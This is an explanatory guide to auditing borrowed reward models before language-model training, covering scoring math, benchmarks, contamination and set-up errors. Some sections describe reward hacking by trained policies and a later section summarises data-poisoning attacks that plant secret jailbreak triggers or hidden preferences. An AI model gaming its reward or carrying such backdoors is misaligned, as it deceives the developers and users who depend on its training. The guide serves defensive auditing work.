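# Auditing a third-party reward model before using it for training

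## What a reward model does and what can go wrong when it is borrowed

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number estimating how much people, or AI raters standing in for them, would like the answer. Developers use reward models late in a language model's training, after it has learnt from large amounts of text and from worked examples of good answers. A training algorithm then adjusts the language model (the "policy") to produce high-scoring answers more often. The scores therefore shape how the finished system writes, what it refuses and which opinions it leans towards.

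Collecting preferences is slow and expensive, so many teams download a reward model that someone else trained. An audit examines the borrowed model before the team uses it for training.

In mathematics and programming, developers now mostly use verifiable rewards instead of reward models, where a program checks the final answer or runs the code. But nobody can write a program that checks whether a short story is good. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) argue that learned preference models remain valuable for such open-ended tasks because they can capture qualities that are hard to write down as rules.

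### Learning a score from pairs

The raw material is the preference pair: two answers to one prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. To build the usual kind of reward model, developers take an existing language model and attach a small output layer, which turns the model's internal state at the end of the answer into a single score, *r*. The textbook account is that of Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for ranking things by paired comparison, then converts two scores into a probability that a rater chooses answer A over answer B:

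$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.223), or about 0.82. In effect, the reward model predicts that raters would pick A about 82 times in 100.

Training compares this prediction with what the rater did. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

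$$L = -\log P(\text{chosen over rejected})$$

If the rater chose A, the loss is −log 0.82, about 0.20. If the rater chose B, the loss is −log 0.18, about 1.70, and a much larger update pushes the two scores towards the opposite order.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so a reward model has no natural zero. Scores of 102 and 100.5 mean the same as scores of 2.0 and 0.5. The offset can even vary from prompt to prompt, because training never compares answers to different prompts. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, a training recipe from Amazon, ran one reward model over several public preference datasets. The chosen answers averaged 17.06 in one and −4.23 in another, and the researchers warn against ranking the datasets by these averages. A rule like "keep every answer that scores above 5" is meaningless until someone works out what 5 means for the prompts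 in question.

The loss also does not account for why a rater chose an answer. In the Arena Human Preference dataset, according to the same team, chosen answers average 1,055 tokens (words or pieces of words) and rejected ones 624. A reward model can lower its loss on such data by giving longer answers higher scores, whether or not raters chose them for their length. A reward model has a reward bias when it consistently favours a feature that its users do not want rewarded.

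### Four kinds of reward model

The model just described is a scalar reward model: one answer in, one number out. Most downloadable reward models are of this kind.

A generative reward model is a language model that judges answers by writing a verdict, with no separately trained output layer. Developers often calculate the score from the probabilities of the possible verdicts. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, had a large Qwen model rate answers from one to five for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. For each quality, they averaged the five possible ratings, weighted by the model's probability for each, then averaged the four scores. In this setup the wording of the rubric is part of the reward model, so auditing the weights under a different prompt means auditing a different reward model.

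Some reward models are implicit in a policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without building a separate scorer, but the result contains one anyway. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, give the formula, which in simpler notation reads:

$$\text{score} = \beta\,\bigl(\log p_{\text{after}} - \log p_{\text{before}}\bigr) + c$$

Here *p*_after is the trained model's probability of the answer given the prompt, *p*_before is the same probability under the model before training, and β is a scaling constant. The score is high when training has made the answer more likely. The term *c* depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. To compute the rest, an auditor needs token probabilities from both models, and an interface that returns only text does not provide them.

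Process reward models score each step in a chain of reasoning. They are trained on steps labeled correct or incorrect to predict the probability that a step is valid given the steps before it. A step can be correct without helping to solve the problem, so, as Lambert notes, its label does not necessarily show whether the solution is on the right path.

### Four uses, and how hard each one pushes

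In reinforcement learning, the policy writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The updated policy then writes new answers, and the process repeats. In best-of-N, the policy writes N answers and the user gets the highest-scoring one, with no retraining. A reward model can also label preference data, by picking the best and worst of several answers to make new pairs, and filter a dataset by removing low-scoring examples. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which presents a benchmark for reward models, lists much the same uses.

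These uses differ in how much they exploit the reward model's mistakes. Filtering exploits them least because it can only keep or drop existing text. Best-of-N can make an answer at most N times more likely, however high its score. When N is 16, an answer that the policy would write once in a million attempts comes out at most sixteen times in a million. Reinforcement learning has no such fixed limit. If a rare kind of answer scores well, the policy writes it more often, which gives the next update more examples to reinforce. The usual way to limit this is to penalize the policy for moving away from its starting point. Reinforcement learning also uses the reward model heavily. One run by Baldo and colleagues took 200 steps with 512 answers each, so the reward model scored over 100,000 answers from a policy that kept changing in response to the scores.

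Labelling falls somewhere between best-of-N and reinforcement learning, depending on the set-up. If the reward model scores a fixed batch of answers once, its errors enter the training set and don't change afterwards. But some teams label continuously. For the smaller Apertus 1.5 model, Xu and colleagues sampled twelve fresh answers per prompt from the current policy, had a judge score them, and trained on the best and worst. This creates a feedback loop, so an auditor should treat it much like reinforcement learning.

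### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines it more formally as optimisation shifting probability towards outputs that maximise the stand-in reward while performance on the true objective gets worse.

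Baldo and colleagues, for example, trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to write stories using a published reward model. Another group had trained that reward model on human preferences between stories, as part of a dataset called LitBench. The reward model's score kept rising, but the Qwen model's score on a separate creative-writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and had fallen to 54.8 by the last step. By then almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for.

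A four-point drop on a writing benchmark is weak evidence by itself, because such benchmarks have quirks. The galactic stories are stronger evidence. They also show a structural weakness in the reward model, which scores one story at a time and so can't penalize the policy for sameness across thousands of stories. The policy's habit of writing for the scorer also appeared in its reasoning. The share of reasoning traces that named the online forum where the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%, although the reward model did not explicitly score the reasoning.

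Wang and colleagues give the standard explanation for why a scorer that works on ordinary answers fails like this. Early in training, answers with higher scores are usually better. Strong optimisation then moves the policy towards kinds of answer that were rare in the reward model's training data. The model's scores for these answers are extrapolations, and superficial features can dominate them. The later part of the run, when the score rises while true quality falls, is called overoptimisation.

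### Who borrows

Borrowing is common practice, including in large and well-documented projects.

The team behind Apertus, a family of open language models from Swiss public institutions, borrowed a reward model. According to its first technical report, *Apertus* (2025), the team used Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B to score answers to about 380,000 prompts. The reward model's makers had fine-tuned it on 26 million preference pairs, and it ranked highly on benchmarks at the time. The Apertus team then converted each score into a rank among ten answers from its own model, which avoids relying on a zero point that the scores lack.

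The team used the scorer only where it seemed safe. For some 73,000 prompts on controversial topics, they had a different model rate answers against a written charter, reasoning that off-the-shelf reward models generally do not reflect the values of a specific population. The follow-up project stopped using scalar scorers altogether, but the judges in Apertus 1.5 are still borrowed models, from the Qwen family.

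The SimPO experiments show how much the choice of a borrowed reward model can matter. Meng and colleagues generated five answers per prompt from a Llama model and used PairRM to pick the best and the worst as a training pair. They later relabelled the data with another reward model, ArmoRM. The trained model's win rate rose from 44.7% to 53.7% on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares answers with a reference model's and a correction removes the advantage of length. They changed some training settings at the same time, so the reward model may not account for all nine points. Still, ordinary DPO gained about eight points from the same switch, while SimPO, the paper's own algorithm, led DPO by at most six points with either reward model. In this set-up, the choice of reward model seems to have mattered more than the choice between SimPO and DPO.

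Of the three recipes, Amazon's puts the most pressure on a borrowed reward model, because it uses the model for reinforcement learning. Chang and colleagues trained a policy from the GLM family against Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. They ran this stage last to give the policy less time to exploit the reward model. On one diverse set of prompts, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Prompts with complicated constraints were also unsuitable, because the reward model could not reliably tell whether an answer had met them. The final run used simpler conversational prompts and a length penalty, and the team shipped the checkpoint from iteration 29. The win rate on a creative-writing test rose from 38.6% to 53.0%, while the other benchmarks the team monitored changed little. So a borrowed reward model can work well, but this team learned its limits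 through training runs.

### What borrowing adds to the risk

Any reward model can be hacked, including one trained in-house. Borrowing makes matters worse in three ways.

- **Unseen training data.** A team that collected its own pairs can count how often the longer answer won, or look up who the raters were and what instructions they had. A borrower with nothing but the weights has to infer all this from the scores.
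- **Mismatch with the new policy.** The reward model learnt from answers that other language models wrote, and the new policy may write differently. Malik and colleagues found that results after reinforcement learning can drop sharply when reward model and policy have different lineages, meaning that they descend from different base models. Amazon's recipe mixed lineages and still made gains, so this is a reason to test, and hardly an automatic veto.
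- **Possible tampering.** A downloaded file may not be the one its makers evaluated, or somebody may have slipped poisoned pairs into the training data so that a rare phrase earns a high score. Accuracy on ordinary pairs could look normal in either case. (The phrase "reward tampering" in the research literature usually means something else, namely a policy that interferes with the process that computes its reward.)

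### The order of the audit

Running the cheap checks first makes sense because any of them can end the audit before anyone pays for a training run. Several steps use counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of one answer that differ, as nearly as possible, in only one feature.

| Step | What the auditor does | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Traces lineage and data; confirms that the model runs as published | Documentation and weights |
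| Benchmarks | Reads accuracy by subject and reruns the relevant parts | Published results, or scores |
| Fit | Scores answers sampled from the policy itself | Scores and the policy; ideally a short training run |
| Known biases | Compares scores on counterfactual pairs, for style and for values | Scores only |
| Unlisted preferences | Searches for features that raise the score unexpectedly | Scores; weights for methods that look inside the model |
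| Deliberate optimisation | Pushes against the reward model until it fails | Scores and the policy for best-of-N; training runs for reinforcement learning |
| Decision | Rejects, repairs or restricts the model | Weights, if the repair involves retraining |

An auditor can learn a lot from a reward model's scores alone. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) bases a statistical test on them. The test computes the Bradley–Terry probability of the correct choice in each pair, alters the prompts or answers in a realistic way, such as by adding typos, and checks whether that probability falls by more than chance would explain and by more than a margin the user sets. A team that can reach a reward model only through a paid interface could run the same test, but it could not confirm which weights are behind the interface or whether they will be the same next month.

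## Checking where the model came from and whether it runs as published

The auditor first reads the model's documentation, then compares the scores from the team's own copy of the model with those its makers reported. Without that comparison, an auditor can spend weeks mistaking a fault in their own software for a problem with the model.

### Reading the documents

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 is a good worked example because its developer, the Chinese company Skywork, released the training data as well as the weights. The answers below come from Skywork's model card on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and from the accompanying paper, *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024).

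| Check | Question | Answer for this model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | What does it descend from? | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Labels | Who picked the chosen answers? | ArmoRM about 71%, people 18%, GPT-4 11% |
| Domains | What were the prompts about? | In the part ArmoRM labelled: 50% maths, 14% coding, 1% creative writing |
| Languages | Which languages did it learn from? | The card gives none |
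| Licence | Who may use it, and for what? | Skywork's own licence, which allows commercial use on conditions |
| Versions | What changed between releases? | v0.2 dropped 4,957 training pairs |
| Omissions | What is missing from the card? | Known biases, and who labelled each part of the data |

The labels deserve the closest look. Most of the pairs come from Magpie, a family of datasets in which Llama models generated both the prompts and the answers. ArmoRM, the reward model from the SimPO experiments, scored five answers to each prompt. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. Anyone who uses the Skywork model therefore also relies heavily on ArmoRM's scores.

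ArmoRM often scored answers from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters above those from models with 70 billion, which gave Liu and colleagues some reason to distrust its scores. They therefore lowered the smaller model's scores before selecting pairs. This changed which pairs entered the dataset, but not which answer won within a pair.

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) examined 27 reward models and policies and traced the lineage of several. The chain continues with INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, whose makers started from the Skywork pairs and had GPT-4o rate how much better each chosen answer was. So although ArmoRM, Skywork and INF-ORM have different makers, their agreement about a doubtful answer is weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be. Reward models can also share a base model and inherit values from it. Six high-ranking reward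 models studied in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) come from three developers, but all are built on Gemma 2 or Llama 3.1.

Only 794 of the 59,539 pairs in the Magpie part of the first Skywork release were creative writing, which matters to a team training a model to write stories. If the language entry is missing, the language is usually English, since developers train reward models mostly on English data. Llama 3.1 and the source datasets have their own licence terms, and Skywork also asks users not to deploy the model in internet services without a security review.

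A model card can omit important details. Skywork's card mentions ArmoRM's scores as a way of selecting good pairs, but a reader has to open the paper to learn that ArmoRM also decided which answer won.

### How benchmark prompts got into the training data

Contamination means that a model's training data contains material from a benchmark, so a high score may partly reflect familiarity with the test material. In 2024, this happened when the first Skywork dataset included material from RewardBench, a widely used set of preference pairs for ranking reward models.

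Lambert, who helps run RewardBench, published the evidence on GitHub (as natolambert) in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination*. A script flagged any training prompt that shared seven or more consecutive words with a benchmark prompt. It found 673 matches, 530 of them in the maths and programming parts of RewardBench.

The overlap with RewardBench came mainly through Magpie Ultra, a dataset whose prompts Llama 3.1 405B generated when given an empty chat. Lambert suspects that Meta had trained Llama on some of the same prompts and that the model reproduced them. Some RewardBench prompts came from popular training sets, so the exact route is hard to establish. Skywork apparently didn't copy anything from the benchmark, so an auditor who only looked for benchmark files in the list of datasets would have missed the overlap.

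For v0.2, Skywork removed 4,957 pairs, all from Magpie Ultra, which cut the number of flagged training prompts from 5,402 to 445. The number of RewardBench prompts with at least one match fell much less, from 673 to 460, so calling the new release "decontaminated" overstates the result. Liu and colleagues describe the remaining matches as scattered and probably harmless.

The overlap probably didn't inflate the scores by much. When the team retrained on the reduced dataset, the 8B model's RewardBench score rose from 92.5 to 93.1 and the 27B model's from 93.8 to 94.3. The script had compared only prompts, and a reward model trained on a prompt with ArmoRM's preferred answer has not necessarily been trained on the benchmark's preferred answer. Liu and colleagues suspect that some of the removed pairs taught preferences that conflicted with RewardBench's. The gains are small enough to be noise,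 but a later comparison of datasets supports the same conclusion. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a RewardBench score of only 68.1 for Magpie Ultra, against 88.1 for a dataset called Infinity-Preference.

Other collections have the same problem. Preference 700K, which several developers have used to train reward models, matched 800 RewardBench prompts.

Skywork did not release the data behind its second generation of reward models, so outsiders cannot run such a script on it. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang (2025) used an indirect test instead. Every prompt in one part of the JudgeBench benchmark includes an instruction to repeat the letter of the answer five times. Wang deleted the instruction and the repeated letters, which should not change which answer is correct. The accuracy of Skywork's flagship model, trained on 40 million pairs, fell from 80.5% to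 66.9%. Four other Skywork models fell by between 4.6 and 5.9 points, with the smallest drop in the version that the Apertus team used.

With only 154 questions, the flagship's extra loss amounts to about a dozen answers. Wang calls the result possible but not definitive evidence of overfitting to the benchmark. Still, the method needs few resources and no access to the training data. The auditor changes a detail that shouldn't matter and checks whether the score drops.

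### Running the model as its makers did

The quickest way to check that the model runs correctly is to reproduce a published score. Skywork's model card includes a toy problem about sharing apples, with a right and a wrong answer. The 8B model should score the right answer 13.6875 and the wrong one −9.1875. If a local copy gives clearly different numbers, its set-up differs from Skywork's somewhere, and the auditor should find out where before going on. The next check is to rerun a published benchmark, which covers more kinds of input.

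The chat template is a common source of errors. It inserts the special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The correct template is the one the developers used in training, even if it contained a mistake. In *Missing BOS token in tokenized text*, a Hugging Face support thread, a user asked why a reward model's template lacked the token that normally opens a Llama 3 conversation. The developers replied that an early bug had left it out during training, so they also left it out when running the model. They estimated that this changed accuracy by less than 1%.

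Instructions can also differ between releases. According to Skywork's v0.2 card, users who apply the template and the tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) separately should remove a duplicate start token. According to a copy of the project's instructions on ecosyste.ms, Skywork had already removed that token from the templates, so users should not rely on the template to add it. A user who follows the wrong page will get two start tokens or none.

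Most scalar reward models return a score even when the format is wrong, but some stop with an error. In *Special tokens in the vocabulary?*, nshen7 reported that ArmoRM stopped because it could not find an expected pattern of tokens.

Mistakes such as using the wrong template are easy to miss because they can have little effect on accuracy. *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, from the newsletter Interconnects, includes runs of one reward model with the right and the wrong template. The model agreed with the dataset's labels 45.2% of the time with the right template and 46.6% with the wrong one. But with the wrong template, the average score of the chosen answers dropped from 3.61 to 2.68, and the average gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank by almost half. An auditor should therefore record the mean and spread of the scores and the average gap, alongside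 accuracy. These score statistics are useful only for comparing runs of the same model. Ghazaryan and Dönmez measured an average gender effect of 26.975 for one reward model and 0.002 for ArmoRM, mostly because the two models score on different scales.

The newsletter describes several other faults worth testing for:

- One family of models gave five identical texts in a single batch scores ranging from −1.98 to −2.74. Scoring copies of one text together exposes this in seconds.
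- A tokeniser cut the end-of-text token off long inputs. The software reads the reward at that token, so it was reading the score from the wrong place.
- Many published reward models have a configuration file with the wrong number of outputs.

Scores vary somewhat even when the model is installed correctly. One strong model's accuracy on 985 prompts rose from 76.4% to 77.6% when the batch size increased from 1 to 20, and Interconnects describes an error of 1–3% as unavoidable on most results. The half-point gains after Skywork's decontamination are smaller than that, so they mean little.

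Numerical precision is one source of that noise. Skywork's example loads the model in bfloat16, a compact number format. Between 8 and 16, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 1/16, so two answers whose true scores differ by 0.02 may come out exactly equal. Higher precision reduces the variation but doesn't eliminate it, and it uses more memory. The auditor should fix the precision, batch size and software versions, then use the same settings in training. Skywork also warns that, for its 27B model, the default method of computing attention (the operation that relates tokens to one another) can seriously degrade the scores.

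### When a set-up error looks like a bias

Ghazaryan and Dönmez show that the framing of a test can greatly change its result. One of their tests uses pairs of sentences about people in various occupations, identical except for the pronoun. In the first version, they gave the reward model the start of each sentence as the prompt and the rest as the answer, with no instruction. Skywork's 8B model preferred the female version in only about 27% of pairs. When the prompt included an instruction to complete the sentence, the figure rose to 39%. ArmoRM's figure fell from an apparently neutral 51% to 41%. An auditor who used only the first version would have overstated Skywork's bias and missed ArmoRM's.

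A test of moral judgement gave an even more misleading result because its prompt didn't fit the answers being scored. The prompt asked whether "the following action" was morally acceptable, but the answer only described an action. INF-ORM-70B scored the acceptable action higher in only 39.4% of properly matched pairs, which made it appear to favour wrongdoing. When the prompt asked for a description of an acceptable action instead, the figure rose to 99.6%.

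These experiments changed the wording of the prompt, not the special tokens, but the lesson also applies to chat templates. A reward model given input unlike its training data may respond to the unfamiliar format. Truncation could be similarly misleading. If the software drops the final token only from long inputs, it distorts the scores of long answers only, and the model would appear to have a preference about length.

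It helps to rerun the identical test with a different batch size and count how many decisions flip. In the pronoun test, 2% to 20% of decisions flipped, depending on the model, so a small preference in that test is not meaningful. It also helps to count ties separately. ArmoRM gave exactly equal scores to 15 of 240 female–male pairs, and the scoring rule credited every tie to the male version.

### ArmoRM's labelled outputs

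ArmoRM seems easier to audit than most reward models. It produces 19 separate scores with labels such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small network then weights the scores according to the prompt and adds them up. If the labels are accurate, an auditor could see which qualities contributed to an answer's reward.

One independent researcher tested this on 800 preference pairs from Anthropic's public dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. An output passed if it ranked the chosen answer higher in at least 65% of pairs and the difference was positive and statistically significant. Only "readability" passed. "Safety" ranked the chosen answer higher in 52% of pairs and "helpfulness" in 43%, which is below chance.

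On RewardBench, however, 17 of the 19 passed, and "safety" reached 85%. The researcher then used HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people had rated each answer on five qualities, to build cleaner pairs that differed clearly in one quality and were close in the other four. "Verbosity" scored the wordier answer higher in 95% of these pairs, although it had scored the preferred answer higher in only 39% of the Anthropic pairs. People often prefer the less wordy answer, so an output can measure its quality well and still predict human preference badly.

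But the 19 outputs overlap more than their labels suggest. Across the Anthropic answers, "helpfulness" and "correctness" had a correlation of 0.94, and the outputs fell into roughly five groups. On pairs chosen to differ in helpfulness, the "safety" output scored the more helpful answer higher 71% of the time, and the "helpfulness" output did so 67% of the time. With only about 200 pairs, that gap is too small to conclude that the "safety" output is better at judging helpfulness.

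One researcher did the audit, and the most striking failure it found is based on the first 800 pairs of a dataset that mixes two labelling instructions. Some of the names the audit uses for ArmoRM's outputs, such as "engagement" and "depth", are not in the list that ArmoRM's developers publish, so anyone repeating the test should first match each output to its documented name. The results provide little evidence about ArmoRM's final score, which the researcher did not set out to test and which does well on benchmarks.

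### Deliberate tampering

Everything so far could go wrong by accident. Researchers have also measured how much an attacker could achieve with poisoned preference pairs.

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) simulated a dishonest annotator who wants a secret word to switch off a model's safety training. With 0.5% of the preference data poisoned, the reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer answer fell from 75% to 44% when the word was present. On ordinary prompts, accuracy held up even with 10% of the data poisoned.

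*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that poisons a reward model's training data without using a secret word. The attack adds preference pairs that favour answers praising or criticising a particular company or cause, and the added pairs amount to between 1% and 5% of the original number. On one dataset, accuracy on normal pairs was 71.8% both with and without the poisoning. Yet the poisoned reward models preferred a planted answer to the one people had originally chosen 88% of the time, compared with 22% for a clean model. In most of the experiments, one round of training on best-of-N answers was enough to double the frequency of the planted content.

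Ordinary accuracy tests miss both attacks because the test pairs rarely contain the secret word or the favoured subject. Inspecting the data may not help either, since Baumgärtner and colleagues found their poisoned pairs hard to tell from genuine ones.

A poisoned reward model does not automatically produce a poisoned policy. Rando and Tramèr had to corrupt about 5% of the data before the secret word reliably worked on the trained policy, and they assumed that developers would reuse the poisoned prompts in reinforcement learning. That assumption fails when a team borrows the reward model but writes its own prompts. Baumgärtner and colleagues also found that using separate data for the reward model and the policy weakened their attack.

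This is only partly reassuring, because the attacker in both studies is an outsider who controls a small share of the data, whereas the publisher of a reward model controls all of it. Other third-party components carry a similar risk. In the game-playing experiments in *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2026), training an agent against a corrupted opponent was enough to plant a hidden trigger in the agent.

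An auditor can check that nobody has swapped the model file since its release by downloading it from the developer's own account, recording the exact version and comparing the file's checksum (a short fingerprint of its contents) with the published one. These checks don't establish that the publisher was honest or had clean data. Safe file formats such as safetensors store only numbers, so loading the weights cannot run hidden code, as it can with some older formats, but the weights may still encode a planted preference.

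Storing the weights in a safe format does not make the other files in the repository safe. The user who reported ArmoRM's error had loaded the model with a setting that lets Python code from the repository run. A team that needs this setting should read the code first, pin its version, and run it on a machine without access to anything valuable.

None of these studies reports a poisoned reward model in public use. They describe only models that researchers poisoned themselves, including a set that Rando and Tramèr released for others to study. The lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety, because the usual accuracy tests would not have detected a poisoned model.

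## Reading reward model benchmarks

A published benchmark score is usually an accuracy. To build the benchmark, developers collect prompts, gather two or more answers to each, and decide which answer is best. To test a reward model, they score every answer separately and count how often the best one comes out on top. For a benchmark made of pairs:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of pairs where } r_{\text{chosen}} > r_{\text{rejected}}}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

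Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be used to compare reward models whose scores run on different scales. The drawback is that a margin of 0.01 counts as much as a margin of 10.

The meaning of the percentage depends on how the best answer was chosen. If a program checked the answers against known solutions, the benchmark measures how well the reward model recognises correct answers. If people voted or a language model judged, it measures how well the reward model agrees with those voters or that language model.

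A benchmark's average score also depends on how its parts are weighted. The original RewardBench contains 2,985 pairs. *BiasScope* (2026) counts 1,431 of them on reasoning and 358 on ordinary chat, so reasoning would make up nearly half of a plain average over pairs. The benchmark's successor, RewardBench 2, gives six domains equal weight, so one prompt in the smallest domain (102 prompts) affects the final score almost five times as much as one in the largest (495 prompts).

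### The general benchmarks

| Benchmark | Contents | What a low score suggests | Main weakness for an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Pairs on chat, safety and reasoning | General weakness | Leading models score above 90% |
| RM-Bench | Right and wrong answers in several styles | The model judges by style | Reuses RewardBench prompts |
| RMB | Real user prompts, with an AI judge picking the winner | Disagreement with that judge | Inherits the judge's tastes |
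| Preference Proxy Evaluations, human part | Votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers | Disagreement with the voters | The voters may not resemble the team's users |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, correctness part | Right and wrong answers to five standard tests | Trouble recognising correct answers | Developers often tune policies on the same tests |
| reWordBench | RewardBench items with typos, paraphrases and similar changes | Scores depend on wording | Tests robustness only |
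| RewardBench 2 | Mostly new user prompts, usually with four answers each | Depends on the domain | Some domains are small |

RewardBench is now mainly of historical interest. It was the first widely used reward model benchmark, and many older model cards include scores from no other. But its prompts and answers came from existing tests, some of the prompts leaked into training data, and the best models have little room left to improve on it.

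RM-Bench is probably the most useful of the older benchmarks to an auditor, because it separates correctness from style. It includes three versions of each right and wrong answer: a short one, a detailed one, and a detailed one with formatting such as headings and bullet points. In the easy part, the right answer has the more elaborate style. In the normal part the styles match, and in the hard part the wrong answer is more elaborate. A reward model unaffected by style would score about the same on all three. A score on the hard part far below the 50% expected from guessing means that the model usually gives the more elaborate answer the higher score.

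Many open reward models do badly on the hard part. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five before trying to repair them, and their accuracy ranged from 44.6% to 60.0%. The same five did even worse on the paper's own test, which was built from Arena votes to set style against preference, scoring between 20.3% and 50.7%. Accuracy also varies by subject. In *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026), RM-Mistral-7B scored 44.4% on the hard part overall but only 16.5% on the chat questions.

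Among reward models that a team might actually borrow, the benchmarks measure noticeably different things, so one general benchmark can't stand in for the rest. Malik and colleagues ran 17 of their own reward models on RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and both parts of Preference Proxy Evaluations, and every pair of tests had a correlation of at least 0.89. But three of the 17 were deliberately trained on reversed preferences and scored near the bottom of almost everything. Without those three, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.78 between RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, and only about 0.46 between RewardBench 2 and the human votes in Preference Proxy Evaluations.

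### RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% are previously unreleased questions that people had typed into a chatbot, and the developers checked the prompts for overlap with twenty common tests of language models. The answers come from 20 models and some human writers. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built on, so a benchmark with answers from only one model family could give that family's reward models an advantage.

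| Domain | Prompts | Correct answer | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Accurate | Contain factual errors |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | Break the constraint |
| Maths | 183 | Reaches the right result | Reach a wrong result |
| Safety | 450 | Declines a harmful request | Comply with it |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question | Answer a slightly different question |
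| Ties | 102 | Any of several valid answers | Invalid answers |

How each domain was built affects how far an auditor can trust its score. For precise instructions, a program checked the constraint, and all four answers to a prompt came from the same language model, which kept their general quality similar. For factuality, GPT-4o labelled the answers and Claude checked the labels. The developers discarded the roughly 30% of cases where the two disagreed, which probably removed many of the hardest ones. They also prompted some models to insert subtle mistakes, which reward models detected more easily than natural ones. A policy's mistakes arise naturally, so the Factuality score may somewhat overstate how well a reward model will detect them.

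Outside Ties, each prompt has one correct answer and three incorrect ones. The reward model gets the point only if it scores the correct answer highest, so random guessing would average 25%.

Scores on RewardBench 2 are about 20 points lower on average than on the first RewardBench. The new prompts are harder, but the format must account for part of the drop, because a model now has to rank the correct answer above three incorrect ones instead of one. A model that ranks the correct answer above any one incorrect answer 90% of the time would rank it above all three only 73% of the time (0.9³) if the comparisons were independent. They share the same correct answer, so they aren't independent, and the real loss would be smaller. Still, a fall from 93% to 73% between the two benchmarks does not mean that a model's judgement is 20 points worse on realistic prompts.

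Ties has its own scoring because its questions have several good answers. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven. The score combines two checks:

- Every valid answer must score higher than every invalid one.
- The gap between valid and invalid answers must be larger than the spread among the valid ones.

Suppose "red" scores 5.0, "green" 4.6, "violet" 4.2 and the invalid answer "brown" 3.9. The model passes the first check because every valid answer outscores "brown". It fails the second because "violet" beats "brown" by only 0.3, while "red" beats "violet" by 0.8. Training on these scores would push a policy towards always answering "red" more strongly than away from "brown".

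Here are selected results from when the benchmark appeared in 2025:

| Model | Average | Precise instructions | Factuality | Focus | Maths | Safety | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 66.3 | 84.6 | 98.4 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b (generative) | 82.1 | 54.4 | 87.2 | 96.8 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (generative) | 79.5 | 61.9 | 75.5 | 80.5 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 81.1 |
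| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4 | 50.0 | 79.9 | 96.4 | 77.0 | 94.0 | 72.9 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7 | 37.2 | 78.5 | 95.4 | 70.0 | 95.8 | 83.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1 | 42.5 | 69.9 | 96.2 | 62.8 | 93.3 | 74.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 72.8 | 44.4 | 74.3 | 90.7 | 61.7 | 89.6 | 76.4 |

The reward model that the Apertus team borrowed had the highest score, 84.1, but it still chose wrongly on about 54 of the 160 precise-instruction prompts. With so few prompts, the 95% margin of error on its 66.3% in this domain is about seven points either way, so differences of two or three points don't reliably show which model is better.

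Precise instructions is also the domain where the models differ most. QRM-Gemma-2-27B is about seven points behind the leader on average but 29 points behind in this domain. Skywork's Qwen3-8B model had a respectable average of 78.4 but scored only 50.0 here, and the lower score was a better sign of the trouble Amazon's team had with complicated constraints.

These standings reflect one point in time, and the general-purpose models in particular have long since been followed by newer ones, so an auditor should take current ranks from the live leaderboard. The developers tried two ways of asking generative models for a judgement and reported whichever worked better, so a team that prompts the same model differently may get a lower score.

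### Tests for bias and social harm

A reward model can choose the wrong answer on a general benchmark because it lacks the knowledge to identify the error. It may also have that knowledge but give too much credit to something irrelevant, such as a confident tone. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, built JudgeBiasBench to isolate the second cause.

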